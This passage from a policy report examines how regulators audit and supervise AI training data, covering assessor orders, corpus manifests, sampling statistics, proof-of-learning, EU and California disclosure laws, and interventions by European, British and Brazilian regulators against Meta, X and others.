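PwC could fairly answer that it did what the orders required. They called for methods generally accepted in the profession, and attestation is one of them. The FTC wrote the orders, received the reports and could have objected. It objected at least once, alleging that Upromise's assessments were too narrow. In the 2017 settlement, the FTC gained the right to approve the scope and design of the company's next assessment. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to oversee privacy "on the cheap".

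### What the FTC changed

Part of the pressure for reform came from a federal appeals court, which in 2018 refused to enforce an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order required security that met "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", as Alston & Bird recounts. An order that vague was hard to enforce and to assess.

Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described the agency's new orders in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020). Assessors must keep their working papers and can't cite certain privileges to withhold them from the FTC. The FTC approves each assessor and reviews that approval every two years. A senior officer must certify compliance annually, and the board must see the written security programme. Fenwick's *FTC toughening stance on data security* adds that assessors must now look for gaps in the security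 programme, and that companies may not mislead them.

Gray had proposed going further, with the FTC hiring and directing the assessor itself and billing the company. She also wanted the agency to publish assessments with fewer redactions and to reduce penalties for companies that reported their own violations. The FTC adopted much of what she suggested on testing and board responsibility, but companies still choose the assessor, subject to the agency's approval.

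California's privacy regulator has moved closer to Gray's model by conducting its first industry audit itself. Kayo, Chong and Myers advise other businesses to treat the audit as a preview. An agency that does its own audits avoids the risk that an assessor will be loyal to its client, but it needs staff who can do the work.

### What an audit of a training corpus would check

An assessor who applied the Facebook method to a frontier developer would ask whether the developer had a policy on lawful data collection, and would learn very little. A useful audit would trace pieces of the corpus back to their origins, which requires four kinds of records.

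The starting point is a manifest, a list of every source in the corpus. Each entry would give the date, the amount of text, how the developer obtained it and under what permission. Entries for synthetic text would also name the model that generated it. Every document in the corpus would carry the number of its manifest entry.

Crawler logs support the entries for web pages by showing when the crawler fetched each page and under what name. The auditor can compare them with an archived copy of the site's robots.txt file, and with the site owner's server logs in case the crawler used a false name.

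Purchase contracts do the same for bought data, but a contract proves only what the seller promised. The auditor should pick people at random from the dataset and ask the seller for evidence that each one consented. If the seller lacks consent from a tenth of the people in the dataset, a sample of 30 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The auditor should also trace the company's payments, downloads and stored files to the manifest, to find sources the developer left out. Anthropic paid nothing for its pirate libraries, so payment records alone would not have revealed them. Network records or a list of the files on its disks should have shown several million extra books.

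Finally, the developer must not be able to alter the corpus after the auditor arrives. It can show that it hasn't by using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of a file. The developer computes a fingerprint for each document, hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single 32-byte fingerprint represents the whole corpus. It files that fingerprint with the regulator before training starts. To prove later that a given document was among 10 billion, it supplies the document and 34 intermediate fingerprints, about a kilobyte of data. If it adds, removes or changes anything, the corpus will no longer match the filed fingerprint.

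The auditor should use random numbers that the developer can't predict to choose which documents to inspect, and should do so only after the developer has filed the fingerprint.

### How many samples an auditor needs

Suppose a share f of the corpus is tainted and an auditor draws n items at random. The chance that every one of them is clean is

(1 − f)^n

For 95% confidence of finding at least one tainted item, this chance must fall to 5%. Solving for n gives

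n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for a small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f. For the 0.1% of chat messages in the worked case, the auditor needs about 3,000 samples. The size of the corpus doesn't matter, so 3,000 samples would do for 15 trillion tokens or for 15 billion.

The number of samples an auditor needs depends on the unit being sampled. If the developer stored each of the 500 million messages as its own document among 15 billion web pages of 1,000 tokens, the messages would be about 3% of all documents, and roughly 100 samples would find one. If the developer packed them into files of 100,000 messages each, there would be only 5,000 files, and the auditor would need about nine million samples. Drawing random token positions and reading the text around each one avoids this problem, since the messages are 0.1% of the tokens however the developer packs them.

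Auditors also won't recognise every tainted item, because a private message can look just like a forum post. If they recognise only a share r of tainted items, they need about 3/(r × f) samples.

| Tainted share of the corpus | Samples if auditors recognise every tainted item | Samples if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
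| One part in 100 million | 300 million | 3 billion |

At five minutes an item, 3,000 samples take 250 hours to review and 30,000 take 2,500, more than a year's work for one person. Either review would cost far less than a $125 million training run. Human auditors can't feasibly do the review in the last row, so their sampling can catch a bad dataset but not a few stolen documents.

The manifest raises the share of stolen text that auditors recognise, because they can ask for the log entry or contract behind a sentence instead of judging whether it looks stolen. An item with no valid record fails regardless of its content. Items with false records are harder to catch, so the auditor also has to test some of the sellers' claims.

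An auditor who finds no tainted data in 3,000 samples can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the corpus is tainted in a way the audit can detect.

Reading samples also exposes private text to strangers, so the Canadian technicians who examined Google's Street View data looked at only five examples of each type. Reuel and colleagues list giving outsiders access to datasets while preserving privacy as another open problem.

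### Proving that the model came from the declared corpus

The checks described so far examine only the corpus that the developer shows the auditor, so the developer could present a clean corpus and train on a different one. Reuel and colleagues treat "proof of learning", evidence that a particular training run produced a particular model, as another unsolved problem.

The basic method comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints and logs the data used between them. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training on the logged data and checks that the result matches the next checkpoint. If the developer had used other data, the weights would differ.

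The match is never exact, because chips that run many calculations in parallel add numbers in varying order and round them differently. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, which a cheater can exploit. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) shows how to forge such logs with less computation than real training requires.

Full coverage would be hard in the worked case. At four million tokens a step, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.75 million steps. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the run has 3,750 intervals between checkpoints, and repeating each one costs about $33,000. If the developer trained on the 15 billion tokens of messages in one block without logging them, the block would fill about four intervals. A verifier choosing intervals at random would have to repeat just over half of the run, at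 a cost of about $66 million, for a 95% chance of including at least one of those four. If the developer instead spread the messages evenly through the run, repeating any interval would give a slightly different result from the developer's, but the difference might be within the tolerance.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check that needs less computation. A model briefly does better on text it has just been trained on, so a verifier can test each checkpoint on the text that the log places immediately before it. If the usual improvement is missing, the log is probably false. This check caught every attack on proof of learning known at the time. But a verifier can only test text it has, so the method is much better at detecting text that the log falsely includes than text that the log leaves out.

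Cryptography offers a stricter guarantee through zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step, on 16 examples, for an image network with 10 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger, and its training run has millions of steps.

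Even a perfect proof would show only that the model was trained on the files the developer declared. If someone had put pirated novels in a folder marked as licensed books, the proof would still be valid, and an auditor would find the novels only by asking to see the licences.

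## Do disclosure laws reveal where training data came from?

Disclosure laws make developers describe their training data publicly, but in much less detail than an auditor would see in confidence. The EU has required a public summary of training content for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and California has required a similar one since 1 January 2026. The largest developers now publish summaries, but an outsider can rarely use them to trace a text to its source.

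### What the EU template requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. A recital, one of the act's introductory explanatory notes, adds that the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that every provider, including developers of open-source models, must fill in. The form covers every stage of training, but not documents that a finished model retrieves to answer a question.

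Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025. If they can no longer find some of the information, they may say so and explain why. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warns that developers might present new models as updates of old ones to use this later deadline.

The developer reports the size of its corpus only by picking a band. The bands for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the largest corpus in the middle band could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The developer then describes its sources, and the form protects some of them much more than others.

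| Source | What the developer must publish | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for "large" ones, a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed by rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for what type of content | Who granted them, and for which works |
| Private datasets from other suppliers | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names of datasets and sellers |
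| Its own crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of website, the top 10% of domains | Other domains, individual pages |
| Its users | Whether it trained on their data, and which products the data came from | How much it used |
| Text from other models | Names of models on the market, a description of any others | How much it used |
| Other sources, such as scanned books | A description | Individual titles |

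Developers must also describe how they respect opt-outs under EU copyright law and how they remove illegal content. To protect trade secrets, the Commission did not require them to reveal the proportions of their sources.

A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of the same type that the developer trained on. For a developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. At about 100,000 tokens a book, a pirate library of five million books, like the one Anthropic copied from LibGen, would come to 500 billion tokens. A developer that trained on all of it and classed it as a public dataset would have to name it. Books3, with 196,640 pirated books, would come to about 20 billion tokens and could go unnamed.

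The rule on crawled websites is more demanding. The developer must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content crawled. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that took text from 20 million domains would list two million, and a personal blog would probably be among the 18 million left out. Bertuzzi (2025) points out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the Commission did not make clear whether developers should rank domains separately for text, images and other types of content.

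The domain rule does not apply to Common Crawl, because the form treats that archive as a public dataset that someone else compiled. A developer must name Common Crawl if it is large enough, but does not have to list the websites in it. Since most developers use Common Crawl, even a complete domain list could omit the sources of much of the web text in a corpus. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on the list.

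The form might not have applied to the earlier cases, since a chatbot that selects stored replies or a face-recognition system probably isn't a general-purpose model. If it had, Scatter Lab would have had to report that it trained Iruda on data from its own apps, which would have revealed the hidden purpose. Clarifai would have had to report a private dataset of photographs, but not that it came from OkCupid. The developer in the worked case, which bought 500 million unlawfully copied messages, could describe them as conversations containing personal data and leave out the supplier's name.

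### California's twelve topics

California enacted its law, AB 2013, in September 2024. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out what a developer must publish on its website:

- the sources or owners of its datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- how many data points the datasets contain, for which it may give a range
- what kinds of data they contain
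- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
- whether it bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- whether and why it cleaned or processed the data
- when it collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
- when it first used the data
- whether it used synthetic data

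The law covers free and paid systems available to Californians that developers released or substantially changed since 1 January 2022. It exempts systems that serve only security or aircraft operation, and defence systems available only to the federal government. It has no general exemption for small companies or open models.

On paper, some of California's requirements are more direct than the EU's. For example, a developer must state whether its data includes personal information and identify the "sources or owners" of its datasets. But California provides no form, no threshold for when a dataset must be named, and no rule on listing domains. OpenAI's California summary groups the data for all its systems under broad headings such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

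AB 2013 also sets no penalty. The state would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Private parties can't seek these penalties, and can sue only if they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California could approach that sum only if a court counted tens of thousands of violations or more.

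### What companies published

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has tracked the EU summaries with help from Mozilla. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turn the Commission's form into 242 checks. One assessor scores each check as 1, 0.5 or 0, and another verifies the result. The researchers weight the scores by importance and average them into two grades between A+ and F. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find and understand it.

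A developer that has committed no breach can still get a low grade, because the researchers also mark developers down for leaving optional fields blank. A developer can also get a high grade when outsiders can't trace its data. Bria AI received an A for usefulness after reporting that it trained its model only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little information. The assessors work from published documents and can't inspect the corpus, so the grades don't show whether a summary is true.

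In January 2026 the researchers found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published none. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small open-source teams could manage a good summary, rich companies could too. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an official at the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, said the same month that larger providers had been hesitant to share information. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that companies were delaying until it could.

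The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. The lab had graded 38 of them, which mostly earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the latest count as 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, with 46 models lacking one. Eleven of the 64 earned a B+ or better for usefulness, and 27 earned a D+ or worse.

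| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

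The lab's list of missing summaries is a preliminary judgment, and one summary may lawfully cover several models. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab could not tell why.

Enforcement probably got more companies to publish summaries. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, but its later list also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Some of the increase must also come from new models and longer searching, since companies often put summaries where few people would look. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act.

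The quality of individual entries varies widely. In its document for Phi-4, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as its official summary. SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source project, used an optional field to say that its Bielik model's data covered Polish and EU legal and administrative material and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A reader can look up those pages, but SpeakLeash lost marks for referring readers to separate papers for its list of public datasets.

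In August the lab reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, yet the lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summaries. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block.

Most providers named Common Crawl but did not say which of its dated snapshots they had used. If they gave the dates, website owners could check whether those snapshots contained their pages. Finding a page there would not prove that a model trained on it, because the developer may have discarded it when filtering the data and removing duplicates. In the Olmo 3 project, fewer than one web document in 25 remained after those steps.

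### The AI Office's first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, fine them and restrict the sale of their models (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mätzler writes that the AI Office had been very cooperative until then, but that it now expected companies to have their documents ready and put extra questions to providers of models that the act classes as a systemic risk.

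*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the EU sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which adds that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the recipients. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says the AI Office is also investigating whether providers have complied with the rules on summaries.

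Under the European Commission's notice, the AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in its training data summary form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the corpus. So an author who suspects that a summary omits a pirated library can't expect the AI Office to search for their book.

The AI Office could still ask a provider for the records behind an entry, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers that might help it find where to look. If it asks only for written explanations, it could miss important facts, as the FTC did when OkCupid's written answers in an earlier, unrelated inquiry did not reveal the data transfer to Clarifai.

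### xAI's challenge in California

xAI, which develops the Grok models, is trying to have AB 2013 struck down. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak about how it builds Grok, and that the law is too vague. It also argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would take its property unconstitutionally. Even a partial account of its sources, it says, could tell rivals what data to collect.

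California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which states can require more easily than other speech. It says that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. It also claims that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues in a supporting brief that courts should be lenient towards laws that require accurate information about commercial products (summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

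On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, applied a less demanding test than xAI wanted, and found that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had not ruled as of 28 November. The ruling will decide only whether to block the law temporarily, and the law remains in force until then.

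xAI has already published a Californian summary, which names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. If that is enough to comply, the law has cost xAI no obvious secret, but it has also told the public almost nothing. If California demands more, the summaries would become more useful and xAI's trade-secret claim would become stronger. The state's argument that it needs only high-level descriptions may help it win, but it would also make it harder to insist on detail later.

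### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues argue that laws like these fail in three ways. One is what they call the specification gap, a mismatch between what a law is for and what it makes companies disclose. To find out whether a corpus included their own name or book, a person needs what the paper calls membership access, a service that answers yes or no about a given text, and neither law requires it.

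Such a service would be expensive and could reveal how a developer prepares its data. It would also need to define a match, since a developer might truthfully deny using an article while its corpus contained a translation. But some goals need much less information. A website owner needs only a crawler's name to block it, and someone choosing a chatbot needs only to know whether its developer trains on chats.

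The paper illustrates the enforcement gap with American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this kind of checking, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and few government agencies have the expertise to check a developer's claims about its data.

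The paper adds that an honest summary can invite lawsuits. A $2,500 penalty for failing to disclose is less than the roughly $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay in the Bartz settlement. A list of crawled domains would also show potential plaintiffs whom to sue. The EU's much larger fines should change this incentive, but no provider had listed its domains when regulators could first impose them.

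Shen and colleagues' third objection, the impact gap, is that accurate information may change nothing. Most readers won't understand a technical summary, and those who do may find that every good model learned from much the same web pages. Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing too much. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame, more products listed it, because over-reporting was less risky than leaving it out. A developer could similarly declare that its data may include every kind of protected material.

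This objection is stronger against California's law than against the EU's. California defends AB 2013 partly by arguing that the summaries help people compare AI systems, but that works only if consumers read them and switch. The EU wrote its form mainly for copyright owners, regulators and researchers, who can act without waiting for consumers. Shen and colleagues recommend helping such intermediaries, and the AI Accountability Lab, for example, made dozens of obscure documents comparable by grading them.

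### Statements that can be proved false

Defenders of disclosure can reply that even a thin summary gives regulators a statement to test, which matters because deception law is of little use against a crawler whose operator has promised nothing. OkCupid's privacy policy gave regulators such a statement by listing the permitted recipients of users' data.

The EU form works in a similar way because it requires some complete lists and yes-or-no answers. A developer must name the crawlers that collected its training data. If a website owner's logs and a later court case showed that the developer had used another crawler under a false name, the list would be false. A single invoice would disprove a developer's claim that it bought no private datasets. A false answer could lead to a fine under the AI Act even if the collection itself was lawful. Shen and colleagues note that competitors might sue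 in California over a misleading summary.

How much a disclosure law reveals depends on how specific the developer's summary is. The AI Accountability Lab found providers writing that they "may use" a technique to remove illegal content, which is true whether or not they used it. "Publicly available data" is almost as hard to disprove. Checking a summary also requires evidence, and for most entries that evidence will be in the developer's own files, which outsiders may be able to reach only through a court.

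Companies that claim the cleanest data therefore have the most to lose from a false summary. Proof that Bria AI had trained on unlicensed pictures would contradict what it told the public. A developer that describes its sources in general terms, as web pages, private datasets, user chats and synthetic text, has made few claims that anyone could disprove.

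## Does supervision before training work better than punishment after it?

Developers publish their EU summaries when a model goes on the market, after most of its training. Some regulators question developers earlier. In the clearest success of that approach so far, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced on 4 December 2026 that, after talks with the regulator, several global technology companies had dropped plans to train their models on people's private messages.

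Excluding copied data before training is much cheaper than any remedy afterward. In the worked example, where a developer discovers 500 million copied messages after training, retraining its three models would cost about $375 million. A company that has not started training gives up only the value of the data, so a regulator can change its plans with a much smaller threat.

### How supervision works

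Under supervision, a regulator questions a company about its plans and obtains changes without finding that it broke the law. The company describes its product and hands over documents such as its data protection impact assessment and its legitimate interests assessment. The GDPR requires the first before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and in the second the company makes its case for relying on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The company can then follow the regulator's recommendations, postpone the product, or go ahead and risk a formal case.

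In Ireland this process is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The Data Protection Commission compares it to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop new products under a regulator's supervision, and says it aims to influence a product's design before any data processing starts.

The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports discussing about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, including language models, facial recognition and age-estimation tools. The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. Most of the discussions ended in recommendations.

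The most common problem was secrecy. Woollacott (2026) writes in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of the supervision staff's decisions involved transparency. Some companies thought secrecy was justified because criminals who know how a fraud detector works may be able to evade it. The DPC told companies that explaining their data processing afterwards does not excuse failing to explain it beforehand. It also criticised notices that are hard to find or that describe features people don't use.

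These figures measure activity more than effect. A product whose maker reworded a notice counts the same as one whose maker dropped a dataset.

### X and Grok

Supervision failed in 2024 with Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. On 7 May, X began training Grok on European users' public posts, but it gave them no way to refuse until 16 July. The DPC had been talking to X about its plans for months. In early August, the DPC asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order to stop the processing, the first time it had used that power as a lead authority.

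On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the European posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made that promise permanent, and the court struck out the case.

The DPC reached an agreement with X within days of going to court, but X had already been using the posts for twelve weeks. The agreement left open whether X could train on public posts at all. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in nine countries, accusing the DPC of avoiding that question and asking what had happened to the European data already in X's systems. The DPC referred the general legal questions to the EDPB, whose December 2024 opinion set out when a company may keep using a model trained on unlawfully processed data.

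In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on Europeans' public posts. It opened a second inquiry into X in February 2026, over sexualised images of real people that Grok had generated. The DPC mentioned no outcome in either case when it announced its AI report in September 2026 or in its December statement.

### Meta in Europe

Meta told European users in spring 2024 that from 26 June it would train its models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. People could object, but Meta would not ask for their consent. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in eleven countries, and on 14 June Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that Meta had agreed to pause the plan.

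Meta started training on the posts on 27 May 2025, eleven months late. By then it had given people longer notice and a simpler objection form, filtered the data, removed some identifying details and updated its risk assessment. The DPC also required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well these safeguards worked. Users who didn't want their posts used still had to opt out, although noyb had wanted Meta to ask them first.

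On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer association's request for an urgent injunction to stop the training. After a preliminary examination, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that people's rights did not outweigh that interest, partly because they could object or make their posts private. The use of sensitive data about other people, such as a friend's illness mentioned in a post, was harder to justify. The court drew on EU case law on search engines and held that the ban on processing such data would not apply until the person concerned asked Meta to remove it.

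The Cologne judges noted that their view matched the DPC's. Hamburg's data protection authority had been considering an urgent ban, but then dropped the idea in favour of a common European approach. The DPC's informal assessment therefore helped settle the matter in Germany, although the DPC had never issued a formal decision that Meta's critics could appeal.

### Brazil's suspension order

Meta's new privacy policy took effect in Brazil on 26 June 2024. On 2 July, the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered the company to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,800) for each day it disobeyed. Meta withdrew some of its generative AI features from Brazil while it negotiated.

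The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August after Meta presented a compliance plan. Meta would notify users by email and in its apps, and offer a simpler objection form that people without accounts could also use. It still could not use data from the accounts of people under 18.

Meta's revenue was about $165 billion in 2024, so the daily fine equaled less than two seconds of it. The company probably complied, as OpenAI had in Italy, because it wanted to keep offering AI products in a large market. Brazil obtained much the same concessions as Ireland in two months instead of eleven, although Meta had already begun processing data under the new policy.

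### The British programme

In June 2024, Britain's ICO also asked Meta to pause training. Meta resumed that September with a simpler objection form, and the ICO said it had not approved the training. That month LinkedIn suspended training on British members' data after the ICO raised concerns. In *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training*, RPC expected further talks before LinkedIn restarted, possibly in a changed form. LinkedIn restarted in November 2025.

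The ICO then set out to question the whole industry. *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024) had reported "a serious lack of transparency" about training data after a consultation that drew more than 200 responses. In 2025 the ICO chose eleven developers to supervise. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) gives the criteria as each company's risk of breaking the rules, its share of the British market and its use of higher-risk training data.

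On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) sorts the changes into clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards.

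Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* describes two changes. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of developing a model. Apple promised to add the purposes of its training data, its safety measures and its filters to its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment. Both changes better explain what a developer does with data, but neither, as described, removes anything from a training corpus.

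The ICO paused its supervision of xAI, the eleventh developer, after opening a formal investigation into Grok that was still under way in October. According to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026), the ICO is investigating both X and xAI over their handling of personal data and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos. The ICO's list therefore leaves out the developer whose conduct it considered serious enough to investigate.

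### A practice that does not fit the law

The ICO also conceded that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with British data protection law, and said it was raising the problem with the government.

Sensitive data is the hardest part. The law allows companies to process information about health, religion or sexual orientation only under a short list of conditions. Jameson's *Mind the gap* explains that none of these conditions fits model development neatly. A crawler that copies billions of pages will almost inevitably collect some of this information, and a developer often can't tell beforehand which pages contain it.

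Jameson describes a partial way out in the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping. A developer might escape the strict ban, case by case, if it meets four conditions:

- its processing resembles what a search engine does
- it did not mean to collect sensitive data
- it could not easily have known in advance that it would
- it takes steps to prevent the data from spreading

A language model fits the first condition awkwardly, because a search engine points to a page and a model absorbs it.

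The admission makes the ICO's ten agreements harder to interpret. A developer can keep every promise in its agreement and still do something the law does not clearly allow. Fining all ten developers would bring the question before a court sooner, but it would punish them for a problem the regulator does not know how to solve. By taking the problem to ministers, the ICO has made it more likely that Parliament will change the law to fit the practice, as EU governments are trying to do with legitimate interests.

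### Private messages and AI agents

The December 2026 statement was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user by operating other software. A user who connects an agent to an email account gives it access to everything friends, doctors and colleagues have written to them there. Those people usually don't know about the agent, so they can't object to it.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) calls training on people's messages "a serious intrusion" on the privacy of users and non-users, and says the practice breaches the GDPR. The DPC does not name the companies that had planned to do this, but says they gave clear commitments not to. Several also promised not to train on sensitive data, and talks about this and other issues continue. The DPC says it will take further action if necessary.

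This is a stronger result than Meta's pause, because the companies gave up a source of data altogether. It also protects people whom an opt-out would not have helped. But the commitment does not appear to cover uses of private messages other than training, such as personalising the answers of a company's agent.

The ICO has taken a similar approach to the same kind of product. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* reports that OpenAI accepted a voluntary monitoring scheme when its Dots assistants reached British users on 2 December. The ICO had used almost the same words about Meta's agent, Muse, a week earlier.

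### What supervision reaches and what it misses

| Intervention | Use of the data when the regulator stepped in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, EU, June 2024 | Planned to start 12 days later | Began in May 2025 with more safeguards |
| Meta, Brazil, July 2024 | New policy in force for about a week | Suspension lifted after two months |
| X, EU, August 2024 | Under way for about 12 weeks | X gave up that batch of posts |
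| LinkedIn, UK, September 2024 | Under way | Restarted in November 2025 |
| Private messages, EU, late 2026 | Planned | Companies dropped the plan |

In the earlier cases of hidden collection, the regulator's final order typically came about five years after the start. The interventions in the table came within weeks of the start or before it. That comparison overstates the advantage of supervision, though, because the companies in the table had announced the change or had to discuss it with a regulator. OkCupid told neither its users nor the FTC that it had given the users' photos to Clarifai, and discussing planned products would not have revealed it.

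Every case in the table also involved data from a company's own services. Such a company has account holders to notify, a privacy policy to change and a regulator that knows which platform to ask about. A developer that crawls the web, buys a dataset or downloads a pirate library has no comparable point when it must announce its plans. Much of that data is already in existing corpora. The ICO's programme covered developers that rely on web data, but the changes it secured mostly concern notices, rights and safeguards.

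Supervision also depends heavily on what the company discloses. The DPC assessed "thousands of pages" of documents for its 180 products. Even nearly 10,000 pages would be only about 55 per product, written by the company under review. A regulator relying on such documents can't detect a dataset they omit, even if it can spot a weak argument. The ICO may soon rely less on companies' own accounts because it can now demand technical reports on models and summon witnesses, according to MLex's *UK data watchdog to use new powers*.

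The commitments are also weaker than an FTC consent order, under which a company can be punished just for breaking a promise. If a company breaks a commitment to the DPC, the regulator generally has to show that the processing broke the GDPR. X's promise was an exception because X made it to a court. The DPC has also not named the companies that dropped their plans for private messages, so users and journalists cannot tell whether a company they suspect made any promise.

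Another difficulty is that nobody can know what the companies would have done without the talks. A company might propose an ambitious plan so that it has something to concede, or drop a plan for commercial reasons and let the regulator take the credit. Australia is a rough comparison. In September 2024 Meta acknowledged to a Senate inquiry there that it had used adults' public posts going back to 2007 for AI training, and it gave Australians no opt-out like the one it offered Europeans. Europe's stricter law explains part of the difference, but that law was already in force in June 2024, and Meta added the additional safeguards only after the DPC stepped in.

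### The regulators' defence

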